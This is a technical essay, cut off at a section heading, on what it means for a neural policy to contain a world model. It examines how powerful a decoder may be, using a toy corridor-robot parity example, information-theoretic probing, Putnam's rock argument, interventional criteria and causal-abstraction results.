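# Bounding decoder complexity when defining what it means for a policy to contain a world model

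## What does it mean to say that a policy contains a world model?

A world model is something inside an agent that represents its surroundings, such as a pattern of activity in a neural network from which a researcher can read the positions of the pieces on a game board. A policy is the rule, now often a neural network, that an agent uses to turn observations into actions. Researchers frequently claim that a policy contains a world model, but they have no agreed test for this. A common proposal is that a policy contains a world model if a function, called a decoder, can recover facts about the environment from the policy's internal state. The difficulty is deciding how powerful the decoder may be.

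Suppose two robots clean the same flat and never bump into the furniture. One keeps a running record of its position and checks it before turning. The other follows an enormous list of instructions, each pairing one exact sequence of sensor readings with one movement. From outside they look the same. The first robot's record corresponds to its position. The second robot has to store its past readings to find its place in the list, and its position follows from those readings, so its internal state also corresponds to its position in some sense. A definition of what it means to contain a world model therefore has to specify which sense matters.

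### Why agent foundations needs an answer

Much of the interest in this question comes from agent foundations, a branch of AI safety research that looks for mathematical theories of what an agent is. Many people in the field suspect that a system which reliably steers the world towards some outcome probably does so by modelling the world and searching for plans. In *Agent structure problem*, the research group Dovetail calls this a "pre-formal conjecture" and traces it, within the field, to a short 2019 post by Scott Garrabrant. If the conjecture is true, we could learn something about how agent-like a system is inside by observing its behaviour. If it is false, some capable systems may not be agents at all, and Dovetail expects those to be less dangerous.

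Wentworth (2022), in *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*, asks for a proof that if a system robustly steers far-away parts of the world into a small set of states, then it very likely has an internal world model and a search process. He would not accept a theorem showing only that the system acts as if it had these things. The world model has to be a subsystem, a data structure that takes in observations, answers queries from the search process, and interacts with everything else only through that interface. He leaves the form of the queries as "a wide-open question".

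That may require too neat a structure. In a comment on the post, a reader described an agent that starts with a rough plan and repeatedly adjusts it. Each time, the agent draws a batch of candidate world models, scores each against the evidence, and shifts the plan towards what would work better under each candidate, in proportion to its score. According to the reader, this agent should arrive at the same plan as one with a neat, separate model, though with more computation. But its overall picture of the world would not be stored anywhere in its memory.

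*Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (Altair, 2024) makes the setting more precise. Policy and environment each have a state. At every step the environment emits an observation, the policy updates its state and emits an action, and the environment updates its own state. One then runs every policy in a wide class of environments, discards the poor performers, and asks what structure the remaining policies share. A giant lookup table, with one row for every possible sequence of observations, could pass this filter without having any meaningful structure. Altair proposes capping the length of a policy's description, because the table grows exponentially with the number of steps. With two possible observations per step, it needs 1,024 rows to cover all ten-step sequences and over a billion to cover all thirty-step ones. Altair concedes that this is not yet a conjecture, because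 a conjecture has a truth value and most of the terms here, including "contains a world model", are undefined.

Theorems published since then constrain what a capable agent's memory must distinguish, but they don't fix what form a world model must take. In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) considers agents that bet on what they will observe after given sequences of actions. Nayebi proves that if an agent's average score is only slightly below the best achievable, its memory must mostly distinguish any two histories that call for opposite, confident bets. But Nayebi counts any internal mechanism from which the relevant probabilities follow as a "predictive world model". And when two near-perfect agents remember only the distinctions they need, the theorem guarantees only that their memories match up to an invertible recoding, so one may be a scrambled version of the other.

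Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, instead measure how many bits of information the best policy provides about the environment. Suppose an environment has *n* states and *m* actions, the agent sees which state it is in, and all possible transition probabilities are equally likely beforehand. There are then *m*ⁿ deterministic policies that choose an action from the current state alone, and each is the best one in an equal share of the possible environments. Learning which policy is best therefore provides exactly *n* log *m* bits about the environment, or 20 bits for ten states and four actions. These bits concern how the environment works rather than its current state, and Harwood and colleagues say that they make no claim about the form of an internal world model.

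### Reading variables out of a network

Experimenters instead look inside the network and try to read information out of it. The rest of this report uses their vocabulary.

A neural network computes in layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The numbers are called activations, and the list at a chosen layer is the representation. An environment variable is a fact about the environment's state, such as the agent's position, that someone wants to recover. A decoder is a function from the representation to an estimate of that variable, and a probe is a decoder trained for this purpose. The decoder class is the set of functions from which the decoder may come. The most familiar class is linear decoders. A linear decoder multiplies each activation by a fixed weight, adds the results and a constant, and, if the variable is a category, applies a threshold or a softmax (a standard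 formula that turns scores into probabilities). Under an extractability definition, a system contains a world model if some decoder from a stated class recovers the environment variables from the system's representation.

*Progress Probes P²* (2026), a paper on monitoring robot policies while they run, collects the activations at every layer of a policy that acts on camera images and a written instruction. It then fits a linear map from those activations to a target feature.

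The rest of this discussion builds on the extractability definition from *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025). The paper's example is a neural network that controls a robot vacuum cleaner. The world, *W*, is a real living room with the robot somewhere in it. An observation function, *α*, turns the world into data. Here *α* is the robot's camera, and the data *X* are its images. The network turns *X* into outputs *Y*, the signals to the motors. Cutting the network at some layer splits it into two parts. The first, *f*₁, maps an image to the activations at that layer, which make up the representation *Z*. The second, *f*₂, maps those activations to the motor signals.

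Li and colleagues then introduce the model, a simpler space *M*, which in the example holds the robot's state on a floor plan of the room. Two functions map into *M*. The first, *φ*₁, maps the world directly to the model, which in the example means that somebody measures where the robot is and marks the spot on the plan. The decoder, *g*, maps the activations to the model.

```
        f₁         f₂
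   X ------->  Z ------->  Y
   ^           |
 α |           | g
   |           v
   W ------->  M
        φ₁
```

The representation *Z* contains the world model *M* if *φ*₁ = *g* ∘ *f*₁ ∘ *α*, where ∘ means "applied after". We can get from *W* to *M* in the diagram either by measuring the robot's position directly or by taking the camera picture, running the network as far as the cut and applying *g* to the activations. Both routes must give the same point on the floor plan for every state of the room.

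It also requires *g* and *φ*₁ to belong to classes of simple functions that the researcher states beforehand. Without this restriction, the equation would rule out almost nothing, because an arbitrarily complex *g* could compute the robot's position itself from whatever information about the image remains. Li and colleagues suggest linear functions, functions that read a single coordinate, and small two-layer networks with a limited number of neurons for *g*. Choosing a class for *φ*₁ is harder because nobody can write down a living room as a mathematical object. They fall back on the class of functions that a person can understand, and admit that this class is vague.

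Li and colleagues work through one real case, a network that Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. One of its neurons tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. Here *W* includes the reviewers and their emotions, *φ*₁ is a human labeller's judgement of the sentiment, and *g* only reads that neuron. It is hard to think of a tighter decoder class. Most findings in the literature need a looser one, and Li and colleagues give examples of acceptable classes but no rule for choosing among them. Two researchers who choose different classes can therefore disagree about whether the same network contains a world model, without either having made a mistake.

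Behaviour alone does not enter into it. Li and colleagues point out that a program could predict every next position in tic-tac-toe perfectly from a table of move sequences, and they think it unhelpful to say that such a program has a model of the game. (They go on to add conditions for ruling out variables that are already plain in the input, that the output demands anyway, or that the later layers ignore.)

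### What the definition leaves out

Many people mean more than this by "world model". The survey *World Models* (2026) describes one as an internal predictive model of how an environment evolves and how that evolution depends on the agent's actions. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) likewise requires action-conditioned dynamics, along with a belief about the hidden state and a way to update it. Li and colleagues deliberately leave out the effects of actions. Under their definition, the vacuum cleaner's network can contain a model of the room without representing what would happen if the robot turned left. This criterion is weak, and they present it as a minimal one. The weakness matters little for the decoder problem, because a researcher looking for dynamics inside a network also needs a decoder to read them out.

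In *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA*, Molinari, Nevali and colleagues (2025) tested whether OpenVLA, a seven-billion-parameter policy that moves a robot arm in response to images and text, contains a world model. They argue that finding the present scene in its activations would prove little, because the scene is in the input. So they trained linear and nonlinear probes to predict how the network's own encoding of the scene would change over the next 1, 3, 10 or 30 steps. Probes on the inner activations did better than probes on the encoded input. Molinari and colleagues conclude that the policy has an internal world model and that the probes had not simply learned the changes for themselves.

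The comparison is sensible, but it is a weak test. The network needs only some predictive power, and more than the baseline has, so passing supports the paper's phrase "some latent knowledge" better than it supports a full model. The predicted changes also follow from the robot's own behaviour, so a network that has nearly determined its next arm movement may have computed much of the coming change in the scene just by doing so.

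No real network will satisfy the definition's equations exactly. Li and colleagues use equations for convenience and intend the definition to hold to a good approximation, where what counts as good depends on the context. They note that earlier work accepted decoders that were clearly better than chance but far from perfect. In such cases, they suggest, the network may be combining a world model with rules of thumb, so that the world model explains only part of what the network does.

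### Three robots

A small example allows one to check the arguments about decoders by hand. A robot starts in cell 0 of a long corridor and makes ten moves. At each move a coin toss decides whether it stays where it is, which counts as +1, or steps one cell to the right, which counts as −1. Call the moves *x*₁ to *x*₁₀. The environment variable is whether the robot ends in an even or an odd cell; let *p* be +1 for even and −1 for odd. Each step to the right switches the cell between even and odd, and each factor of −1 switches the sign of a product, so

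*p* = *x*₁ · *x*₂ · … · *x*₁₀.

A robot that steps right at moves 2, 5 and 9 and otherwise stays put ends in cell 3. The product contains three factors of −1, so *p* = −1, as expected for an odd-numbered cell.

A parity counter flips a stored bit on one kind of input and leaves it unchanged on the other. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) uses it as its elementary example of a system with a state to track. A network can compute parity by updating a stored bit at each input. A single layer of a transformer (the architecture behind most language models) can instead add up all the inputs at once and check whether the total is even, and a wide enough network can memorise the answer for every sequence. All three methods produce the same outputs. When Liu and colleagues trained shallow transformers on a range of such tasks, the networks learned shortcuts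 rather than step-by-step tracking, and the shortcuts worked poorly on sequences of unfamiliar length.

*(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025) reports a similar split in language models trained to work out the order of a set of objects after a series of reshuffles, a task in which the state is again the product of the moves. Each model learned one of two mechanisms. Some multiplied neighbouring moves together in ever larger blocks. Others first computed a parity, which rules out half of the possible orders, and then worked out which of the remaining orders was correct. Which mechanism a model learned was largely a matter of chance, but it sometimes made a marked difference to performance on long sequences. Networks trained on the same task can therefore differ internally in ways that later affect their performance, which is a practical reason to specify what the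 difference is.

The corridor robot could work internally in any of three ways. In each case, its state is a list of 16 numbers, and any number it does not need stays constant.

| Robot | What the state holds | After steps at moves 2, 5 and 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | the ten moves, *x*₁ to *x*₁₀ | +1, −1, +1, +1, −1, +1, +1, +1, −1, +1 |
| Tracking | the parity, *p* | −1 |
| Masking | a random sign, *s*, and the product *s* · *p* | −1, +1 (if *s* = −1) |

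Before it sets off, the masking robot observes a signal that is +1 or −1 with equal probability and is independent of the moves. It stores this sign in one coordinate and the product of the sign and the parity in another. An engineer could fit any of the three robots with an output stage that lights a lamp whenever the cell is even, and an observer could not tell the robots apart by their lamps.

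In the terms of Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, *W* is the corridor and what has happened in it, *X* is the record of the moves (with the random sign, for the masking robot), *Z* is the list of 16 numbers, and *M* is a single number that should equal *p*. The map *φ*₁ takes the robot's cell and returns whether it is even, which is simple, so only the complexity of *g* is in question. For the tracking robot, *g* copies one coordinate. For the masking robot it multiplies two coordinates, because *s* · *s* · *p* = *p*. For the copying robot it multiplies ten. All three functions give the right answer every time. If we admit all of them to the decoder class, we must accept that the copying robot contains the parity of its position, although it has only kept a log of its moves. Excluding any of them requires a reason for drawing the line there.

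## Why does an unrestricted decoder find a world model almost anywhere?

The copying robot passes the extractability test because its decoder computes the parity that the robot never computed. The same trick works very generally, and the proof is short. Let *f* be the function that turns an input *x* into a representation, and let *h* be the function that gives the value of the environment variable for that input. Suppose that *f* is injective, which means that it never turns two different inputs into the same representation. Then *f* has an inverse, *f*⁻¹, on the representations it can produce, and we can define a decoder

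*g*(*z*) = *h*(*f*⁻¹(*z*)).

For every input, *g*(*f*(*x*)) = *h*(*f*⁻¹(*f*(*x*))) = *h*(*x*), so the decoder is always right. It recovers the input from the representation and then computes the variable from the input. The proof holds for any invertible *f* and any *h*. In the diagram of Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, the variable is a function of the input when *φ*₁ = *h* ∘ *α*, and this *g* then satisfies their equation exactly.

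For the copying robot, *f* writes ten moves into ten coordinates, *f*⁻¹ reads them back, and *h* multiplies them. A decoder can also use the same log to compute the number of the cell, whether the robot ever stayed put twice in a row, and whether it took a prime number of steps. There are 1,024 possible sequences of ten moves, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ (more than 10³⁰⁸) yes-or-no variables that depend on them. An unrestricted decoder can recover all of these from the log, but only the parity from the tracking robot's state, apart from variables that always have the same value. If we count variables, the copying robot therefore has by far the richer world model, even though it does less with its input.

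A perfect decoder exists if and only if *f* never merges two inputs that differ in the variable, so *f* need not be injective. The tracking robot merges 512 sequences of moves into each of its two states, but it never merges an even sequence with an odd one. The masking robot has four states and also keeps even and odd sequences separate.

Real networks may well meet the stronger condition too. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argue this in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* for BERT, a language model that gives each word in a sentence a list of numbers that depends on the whole sentence. There are only countably many sentences but uncountably many lists of real numbers, so they consider it a mild assumption that no two lists coincide. They add that even if every list were drawn at random, the probability of drawing the same one twice would be zero. An unrestricted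 decoder could therefore recover the grammar of every sentence from a table that pairs each sentence with random numbers, even though no sentence was analysed to make the table.

The counting argument isn't a proof about any particular network. Many networks replace negative numbers with zero between layers, which can merge inputs. Computers also store numbers with limited precision, which Pimentel and colleagues set aside. Limited precision may not restrict the decoder much, though. Sixteen numbers of 16 bits each can take 2²⁵⁶ combinations, or about 10⁷⁷. That is too few to give every possible camera image its own representation, but far more than the number of images any robot will ever record.

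### What no decoder can recover

Even an unrestricted decoder cannot recover information that is missing from the robot's state. If the tracking robot's stored parity is −1, for example, the robot could be in cell 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9. Of the 512 sequences of moves that end in an odd cell, 252 end in cell 5, so the best possible decoder guesses cell 5 and is right 49% of the time. More computing power would not help, because the robot has not kept the information that distinguishes the odd cells. The robot never receives any information about some other variables. If a coin toss decides whether the corridor is lit, and the robot has no light sensor, every decoder applied to any of the three states will be right about the light half the time.

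Mutual information makes this precise. The entropy of a variable, *H*(*T*), is the uncertainty about it in bits, and *H*(*T* | *R*) is the uncertainty that remains, on average, for someone who knows the representation *R*. Their mutual information is the difference:

*I*(*T*; *R*) = *H*(*T*) − *H*(*T* | *R*).

For a variable *T* with finitely many values, a perfect decoder exists exactly when *H*(*T* | *R*) is zero, meaning that the representation *R* carries all the information about *T*. The parity of the corridor robot's cell has an entropy of 1 bit, and all three robots carry that bit. The copying robot carries all of the roughly 2.7 bits of entropy in the cell number, and the tracking robot carries 1 of them. The masking robot's two active coordinates carry the parity bit only together, and neither alone carries any information about it.

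A theorem called the data-processing inequality states that no function can add information. For any function *c*,

*I*(*T*; *R*) ≥ *I*(*T*; *c*(*R*)).

A network's representation is a function of its input, so it cannot carry more information about the room than the camera image did. A memory card holding the robot vacuum cleaner's camera images therefore passes the unrestricted test for every variable that the network does, and possibly for others that the network has erased. The unrestricted test measures how much of the information in the data has survived. This is a real property that varies between networks, but a recording preserves all of the information.

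### The case for using the strongest probe

Pimentel and colleagues start from the same mathematics and argue against restricting the decoder. Researchers who probe language models have often preferred simple probes because they think a simple probe can find linguistic structure in a representation but cannot learn the task itself. Pimentel and colleagues reply that probing is naturally understood as estimating the mutual information between *R*, BERT's representation of a word, and *T*, a property such as the word's part of speech.

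Nobody can calculate that mutual information directly, because nobody knows the true probabilities, but a probe provides a bound on it. Suppose that a probe *q* assigns a probability to each possible label. Its cross-entropy, *H*_q(*T* | *R*), is the average of −log₂ of the probability it gave to the correct label. This splits into two parts:

*H*_q(*T* | *R*) = *H*(*T* | *R*) + KL.

The last term, the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones, and it is never negative. Therefore

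*I*(*T*; *R*) ≥ *H*(*T*) − *H*_q(*T* | *R*).

A poor probe makes the bound too low, and the best probe brings it closest to the true value, however complex that probe is. For the copying robot, the linear probe with the lowest cross-entropy gives even odds for every log. Its cross-entropy is 1 bit, so the estimate of how much information the robot's state carries about the parity is 1 − 1 = 0 bits. A probe that multiplies the ten moves has a cross-entropy of zero, so its estimate is 1 bit, which is correct.

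Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks as a check on powerful probes. They asked whether an accurate probe reveals structure in the representation or has "just learned the task". Pimentel and colleagues argue that this is a false dichotomy because the two are the same in terms of information.

They then follow their position to an awkward conclusion. If no two sentences share a representation, BERT has an inverse, and we can apply the data-processing inequality twice, once to BERT and once to the inverse. With *S* for the sentence,

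*I*(*T*; *S*) ≥ *I*(*T*; BERT(*S*)) ≥ *I*(*T*; BERT⁻¹(BERT(*S*))) = *I*(*T*; *S*).

The upper and lower bounds are equal, so we know before running any experiment that BERT's representations carry exactly as much information about syntax as the plain sentence. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that looking for syntax in such representations is "nonsensical" under their definition of probing.

They look for a more informative comparison in what they call a control function, a function that deliberately removes information from the representation. Theirs discards the context. It works out which word a representation belongs to and then looks up a fixed vector for that word, the same in every sentence. "Love" gets one vector whether it is the subject, as in "love is blind", or the object, as in "greed can blind love". The gain is the information lost by this step:

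gain = *I*(*T*; *R*) − *I*(*T*; *c*(*R*)) = *H*(*T* | *c*(*R*)) − *H*(*T* | *R*).

Pimentel and colleagues estimated the gain for a multilingual version of BERT in eleven languages, on two tasks. One was to label a word's part of speech, and the other was to label its grammatical relation to another word (the dependency label). In keeping with their argument they used deep neural networks as probes, trained 50 for each estimate, and kept the one that did best on validation data. The fixed vectors came from fastText, a method that learns one vector per word. These are the results for three of the languages, in bits:

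| Task | Language | Entropy of the label | Left after BERT | Left after fastText | Estimated gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | English | 3.61 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.16 |
| Part of speech | Korean | 3.04 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| Part of speech | Turkish | 3.03 | 0.36 | 0.23 | −0.13 |
| Dependency label | English | 4.48 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| Dependency label | Korean | 4.17 | 0.40 | 0.76 | 0.36 |
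| Dependency label | Turkish | 3.95 | 1.12 | 1.17 | 0.05 |

Most of what a probe can learn about a word's grammar comes from the word's identity. For parts of speech, BERT beat fastText in only five of the eleven languages, and by less than 9% of the label's entropy. For dependency labels, BERT did better in all eleven, but the largest gain, in English, was about 12%, and in five languages the gain was under 5%.

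By the data-processing inequality, the true gain cannot fall below zero, so an estimate of −0.13 must be an error. The error is the difference between two Kullback–Leibler terms, one for each probe, and *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) points out that it is small when the two probes fit their targets about equally well. In Turkish, the probe evidently had more trouble extracting the part of speech from BERT's representations than from fixed word vectors, even though BERT's must contain at least as much information.

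A second baseline supports the same point. It replaced fastText with vectors that start out as arbitrary labels for the words. With these vectors, 0.88 bits of uncertainty about Turkish parts of speech remained, compared with 0.23 bits with fastText. In theory both sets of vectors carry the same information, because each only identifies the word. The 0.65-bit gap must therefore come from how much a probe could learn from a limited number of examples. Pimentel and colleagues set out to measure information, but their results also depend heavily on how easily a probe can extract it.

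They acknowledge that with perfect probes, the gain would only measure how much information a sentence adds about a word's grammar beyond the word itself. That is a fact about language, and it is the same for every network that loses no information about the sentence. They recommend studying "ease of extraction" instead, but do not try to define it. They warn that counting a probe's layers would not work as a definition, because a network with a single hidden layer can represent practically any function if the layer is wide enough.

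Pimentel and colleagues' case for strong probes holds for some questions. A hospital that wants to know whether a network has discarded patients' names should use the strongest probe available, because a weak one might miss names that are still there. But the argument assumes that containing something means carrying information about it. Under that assumption, a log of moves contains a world model as much as a running record of position does, and the memory card contains one as much as the network does. Pimentel and colleagues do establish that we can't defend a limit on the decoder as a way to measure information more accurately. The limit needs another justification, such as an interest in how the information is arranged or how much work remains to be done on it.

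### Rocks, walls and automata

Philosophers faced a similar problem when they asked what it takes for a physical object to run a program. In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary open physical system realises every finite automaton, an abstract machine with a fixed list of states and rules for moving from one to the next. *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) goes through Putnam's construction step by step.

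Putnam assumes that a rock is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, since signals from natural clocks constantly reach it. We can therefore divide its history from 12:00 to 12:07 into seven one-minute stages, *s*₁ to *s*₇, with no state in common. If *a* means "in stage *s*₁, *s*₃, *s*₅ or *s*₇" and *b* means "in stage *s*₂, *s*₄ or *s*₆", the rock passes through *a*, *b*, *a*, *b*, *a*, *b*, *a*. This matches the sequence ABABABA of an automaton that alternates between states A and B. The same method works for any other automaton of this kind.

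Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, similarly claimed that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in the movement of its molecules has the same structure as the program. He thought a stricter definition of computation could probably block this result, but would not answer his deeper objection that whether something counts as a symbol always depends on an observer's interpretation.

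Chalmers objects that the rock does not support the right counterfactuals. To run an automaton, a system in the state corresponding to A must go on to the state corresponding to B however it came to be in the first state, and the same must hold for every rule of the automaton, including rules that a particular run never uses. Putnam's mapping covers one history under one set of conditions. If someone had warmed the rock at 12:03, it might have entered a state that the mapping does not include. Chalmers does not rely on the objection that *a* and *b* are artificial states, because he sees no objective distinction between natural and unnatural states that could rule them out. Anyone who wants to exclude decoders for being contrived faces the same doubt.

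But Chalmers then shows that repairing the construction takes only a clock, which reliably passes through a sequence of states, and a dial, which stays wherever it is set. Each dial setting can stand for a different starting state, so the settings together cover all the automaton's states, and all the counterfactuals hold. Every system with a clock and a dial therefore runs every automaton that takes no input. Chalmers concludes from this that such automata are too simple to describe a mind.

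Automata with inputs are harder to map onto a system, because the mapping has to give the right next state for whatever input arrives. Chalmers meets this requirement by supposing that the system keeps a record of all its inputs. We can map each possible record to the state that the automaton would have reached after those inputs. A different input would have produced a different record, which would still map to the right state. So any system with an input memory and a dial runs every automaton that has the same outward behaviour. For example, a machine that always outputs zero, with a recorder attached, runs an automaton that tests numbers for primality and then outputs zero regardless. Chalmers calls this result counterintuitive but sees no way around it for automata of this type.

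The copying robot is an input memory. If each log is mapped to its parity, the robot runs the two-state parity counter, including all its counterfactual transitions, until the log is full. It doesn't need a dial, since suitable moves lead to both states. The counterfactual requirement that rules out Putnam's rock therefore does not rule out the copying robot.

Chalmers responds by changing the type of automaton. In a combinatorial-state automaton, each state has several components, and a system that runs it must have a separate physical part for each component. This excludes some input memories. Suppose that the model is to have two components, the parity and the latest move. The parity depends on all ten stored moves, so its part must take in the whole log, and nothing is left over for the latest move. With the parity as the only component, however, the copying robot passes as before, and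 a robot with two copies of its log would pass with both. The requirement makes trivial mappings more expensive for complicated models but sets no limit on how much computation a mapping may do within a single part. (Scott Aaronson's later reply to Putnam is about exactly this cost.)

The dispute is still open. Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, report arguments that someone free to divide up a system's states at will can match even the full set of counterfactuals. They also discuss a separate worry, that consciousness presumably depends on what a brain actually does, so what it would have done in other circumstances should not matter. That worry does not apply to world models, because to claim that a robot contains a model of the room is to claim that the robot's internal state would have been different if it had been somewhere else.

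A decoder, like Putnam's mapping, can supply whatever the system lacks. The two differ in when they are chosen. Putnam builds his mapping afterwards, when he already knows which states the rock has passed through, while a researcher fixes a decoder and then tests it on new inputs. Suppose a rock lies in the corridor while the robot makes its ten moves. Afterwards we could pair each state of the rock with the parity of the robot's cell at that moment. On the next run the rock would pass through new states, which the pairing does not cover. A decoder fixed in advance would be right half the time, because the rock's states carry no information about the coin tosses. Testing on new runs rules out the rock and Searle's wall, but the copying robot would pass any number of such tests.

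In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) examine the old problem in neural networks, partly in response to a theorem that an unrestricted mapping can match almost any network to any algorithm. They are inclined to accept the permissive definition but to deny that every claim true under it explains something. An explanation should help us predict what the system will do in situations we have not observed, and a mapping unrelated to how the system works is unlikely to help with that.

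Requiring prediction rules out a decoder fitted too closely to ten-move runs, but another decoder can still find the parity in the copying robot's log. Suppose the three robots make an eleventh move, and the copying robot writes it into an unused coordinate. A decoder that multiplies only the first ten numbers is now wrong whenever that move is a step to the right, while the decoder that reads the tracking robot's one active coordinate is still correct. But if all coordinates not yet used are set to +1, a decoder that multiplies all 16 numbers gives the right parity for any run of up to 16 moves.

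## Does it help to require that the network use the variable?

One way to strengthen the definition is to require that the network use the decoded variable, which can be tested by changing the variable inside the network and observing what the network does. If the robot vacuum cleaner steers by a stored position, altering that position should make it steer as it would from the new spot. Under this requirement, a variable that remains in the activations but never affects the motors does not count as part of a world model.

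Li and colleagues illustrate the need for this requirement with a representation in two halves. One half contains a world model, such as the robot's position on the floor plan, and the later layers read only the other half. A decoder can find the position, but the network doesn't use it to compute its output. Restricting the decoder class does little to rule out such cases, because when a layer has many activations, even a linear function can probably pick out some simple fact about the world that the later layers don't use.

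They propose two conditions, one strict and one looser. Recall that *f*₂ is the part of the network after the cut, which turns activations into outputs. A world model *M* is causally complete if there is a function *φ*₂ from *M* to the outputs such that

*φ*₂ ∘ *g* = *f*₂.

Decoding *M* and then applying *φ*₂ gives the same output as running the rest of the network. Nothing else in the representation affects the output, so anyone who alters the activations can predict the effect from *M* alone. Li and colleagues think this may be achievable for small networks trained on synthetic tasks, but doubt that anyone will find a complete world model inside ChatGPT.

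The looser condition asks *M* to determine only one aspect of the output. If *h* is the function that extracts this aspect, *M* is causal when

*h* ∘ *f*₂ = *φ*₂ ∘ *g*,

provided that the aspect varies from one input to another. Their example is again the neuron that tracks sentiment in Amazon reviews. Radford and colleagues fixed it at zero, and the network wrote negative text. When they fixed it at one, the text was positive. The neuron does not determine the next character, but it does control the sentiment, which a human reader can judge. Li and colleagues add that it makes sense to test the equation on activations that no input produces, since an intervention can easily create some.

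Suppose that each corridor robot has the output stage that lights a lamp in even cells. An unrestricted decoder can recover 2¹⁰²⁴ yes-or-no variables from the copying robot's log, but only the parity and its opposite are causally complete. For any other yes-or-no variable, some logs that share a value differ in whether they light the lamp. Variables with more values can also meet the conditions. The cell number does, because the lamp depends on it, though only through its parity. If someone cut the wire between the log and the lamp, the parity would still be decodable, but no variable would meet the conditions.

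This is a large reduction, but it does not help with the original problem, because the parity passes in all three robots. In the copying robot, *g* multiplies the ten moves and *φ*₂ lights the lamp if the result is +1. The robot's output stage does the same, so the equation holds. Changing one move in the log also changes the lamp, as a change of parity should. This shows that the lamp depends on the parity, but not that the robot had computed the parity by the time we looked inside. The output stage computes it later, and the decoder duplicates that computation.

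### Swapping values between runs

Causal abstraction applies the same idea to whole algorithms. A researcher proposes an algorithm that the network might follow, with named intermediate variables and a rule for computing each one. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if changing its variables has the same effects as making the corresponding changes inside the network.

In the masking robot, for example, the two active coordinates hold a random sign *s* and the product *s* · *p*, and the output stage multiplies them to set the lamp. We can test the simplest algorithm for the lamp, which computes the parity *v* and lights the lamp if *v* = +1.

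1. Pick two runs, a base and a source. Let the base have *s* = +1 and *p* = +1, so that its state is (+1, +1) and the lamp is on. Let the source have *s* = −1 and *p* = −1, so that its state is (−1, +1) and the lamp is off.
2. In the algorithm, rerun the base but replace *v* with its value from the source. Now *v* = −1, so the lamp should go off.
3. Make the corresponding replacement in the robot's state, let the output stage run, and see whether the lamp does go off.

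This replacement is called an interchange intervention. The share of base–source pairs for which the network's output matches the algorithm's is the interchange-intervention accuracy.

For step 3, we have to decide which part of the robot's state corresponds to *v*. The second coordinate is +1 in both runs, so swapping it changes nothing and the lamp wrongly stays on. Over all pairs of runs, swapping that coordinate works only when the two random signs agree, so the accuracy is 50%. Swapping the first coordinate does no better.

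An alignment map solves this. It is an invertible function that re-expresses the state, so we can make the swap in the new coordinates and then convert back. Here we can use the map that turns (*u*, *w*) into (*u*, *u* · *w*), which makes the second number the parity. The base becomes (+1, +1) and the source becomes (−1, −1). Replacing the base's second number with the source's gives (+1, −1), which stays the same when converted back. Its product is −1, so the lamp goes off. With this map the accuracy is 100%.

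But the copying robot also reaches 100%. Its alignment map keeps the first nine moves and replaces the tenth with the product of all ten. If we swap in the product from another run and convert back, the tenth move takes whichever sign makes the product of all ten match that run's. The lamp responds correctly every time, and the robot could have recorded the altered log on an ordinary run. So interventions can't distinguish the three robots either, unless we limit what the alignment map may do.

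Nobody can work out the map by hand for a real network, so researchers use distributed alignment search, which fixes the number of coordinates for each variable and adjusts the map by gradient descent until the network's outputs under intervention match the algorithm's. They then measure the accuracy on new pairs. Most of this work has used linear maps, usually rotations, although the definition of causal abstraction does not require them.

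### Any network, any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved what happens without that restriction. Their theorem states that for any algorithm and any network satisfying five assumptions, there is an alignment map under which the algorithm is an abstraction of the network for all interchange interventions. The assumptions are:

- **Countable inputs.** One could list all the possible inputs in a sequence, even if it never ended. This holds for strings of text and for digital images.
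- **Injective layers.** No two inputs lead to the same activations at any layer.
- **Output-surjective layers.** At every layer, for each possible answer, there is some setting of the activations that makes the network give that answer.
- **Matchable ordering.** The network has a separate neuron for each variable of the algorithm, in layers that follow the order of the computation, with at least one neuron left over in every layer.
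- **A network that solves the task.** It gives the right answer for every input.

These assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random weights has injective layers with probability one, if we ignore rounding, and they observed no collisions in the small networks they tested. The assumption about outputs can fail in principle because a language model's last layer may be too narrow to make every word the top choice, but in practice language models seem able to produce all of their words. None of the assumptions requires the network to compute anything like the algorithm's intermediate variables.

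The proof relies on there being far more real numbers than inputs. With countably many inputs, the network can reach only countably many states at a given layer. The alignment map can therefore give each state new coordinates, each of which is enough on its own to identify the state, and hence the input. We can then read any variable of the algorithm from whichever coordinate we assign to it. This is the unrestricted decoder from before, which recovers the input and computes the variable itself.

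Suppose we swap one coordinate between runs. The swapped coordinate identifies the source and the others identify the base, so together they determine what the algorithm would output. If no run without a swap at this layer produces this mixture of coordinates, we can choose to convert it back to activations from which the rest of the network gives that output. Since the network is continuous, uncountably many settings of the activations give each output, while there are only countably many mixtures. We can therefore give each mixture its own setting, which keeps the map invertible.

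In this construction, the map performs the whole algorithm by identifying both inputs, computing the answer, and picking activations that produce it. The later layers only need to be able to produce every possible answer.

As with decoders, a network that keeps its whole input can match more algorithms than one that has reduced it. For example, one algorithm computes the parity of the first five moves and the parity of the last five, then multiplies them. The copying robot's final state fits this algorithm under a suitable map, because the log contains both halves, while the tracking robot's final state contains only the overall product and so doesn't fit. The theorem doesn't apply to the tracking robot, because its states merge different inputs.

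### Learned maps on trained and untrained networks

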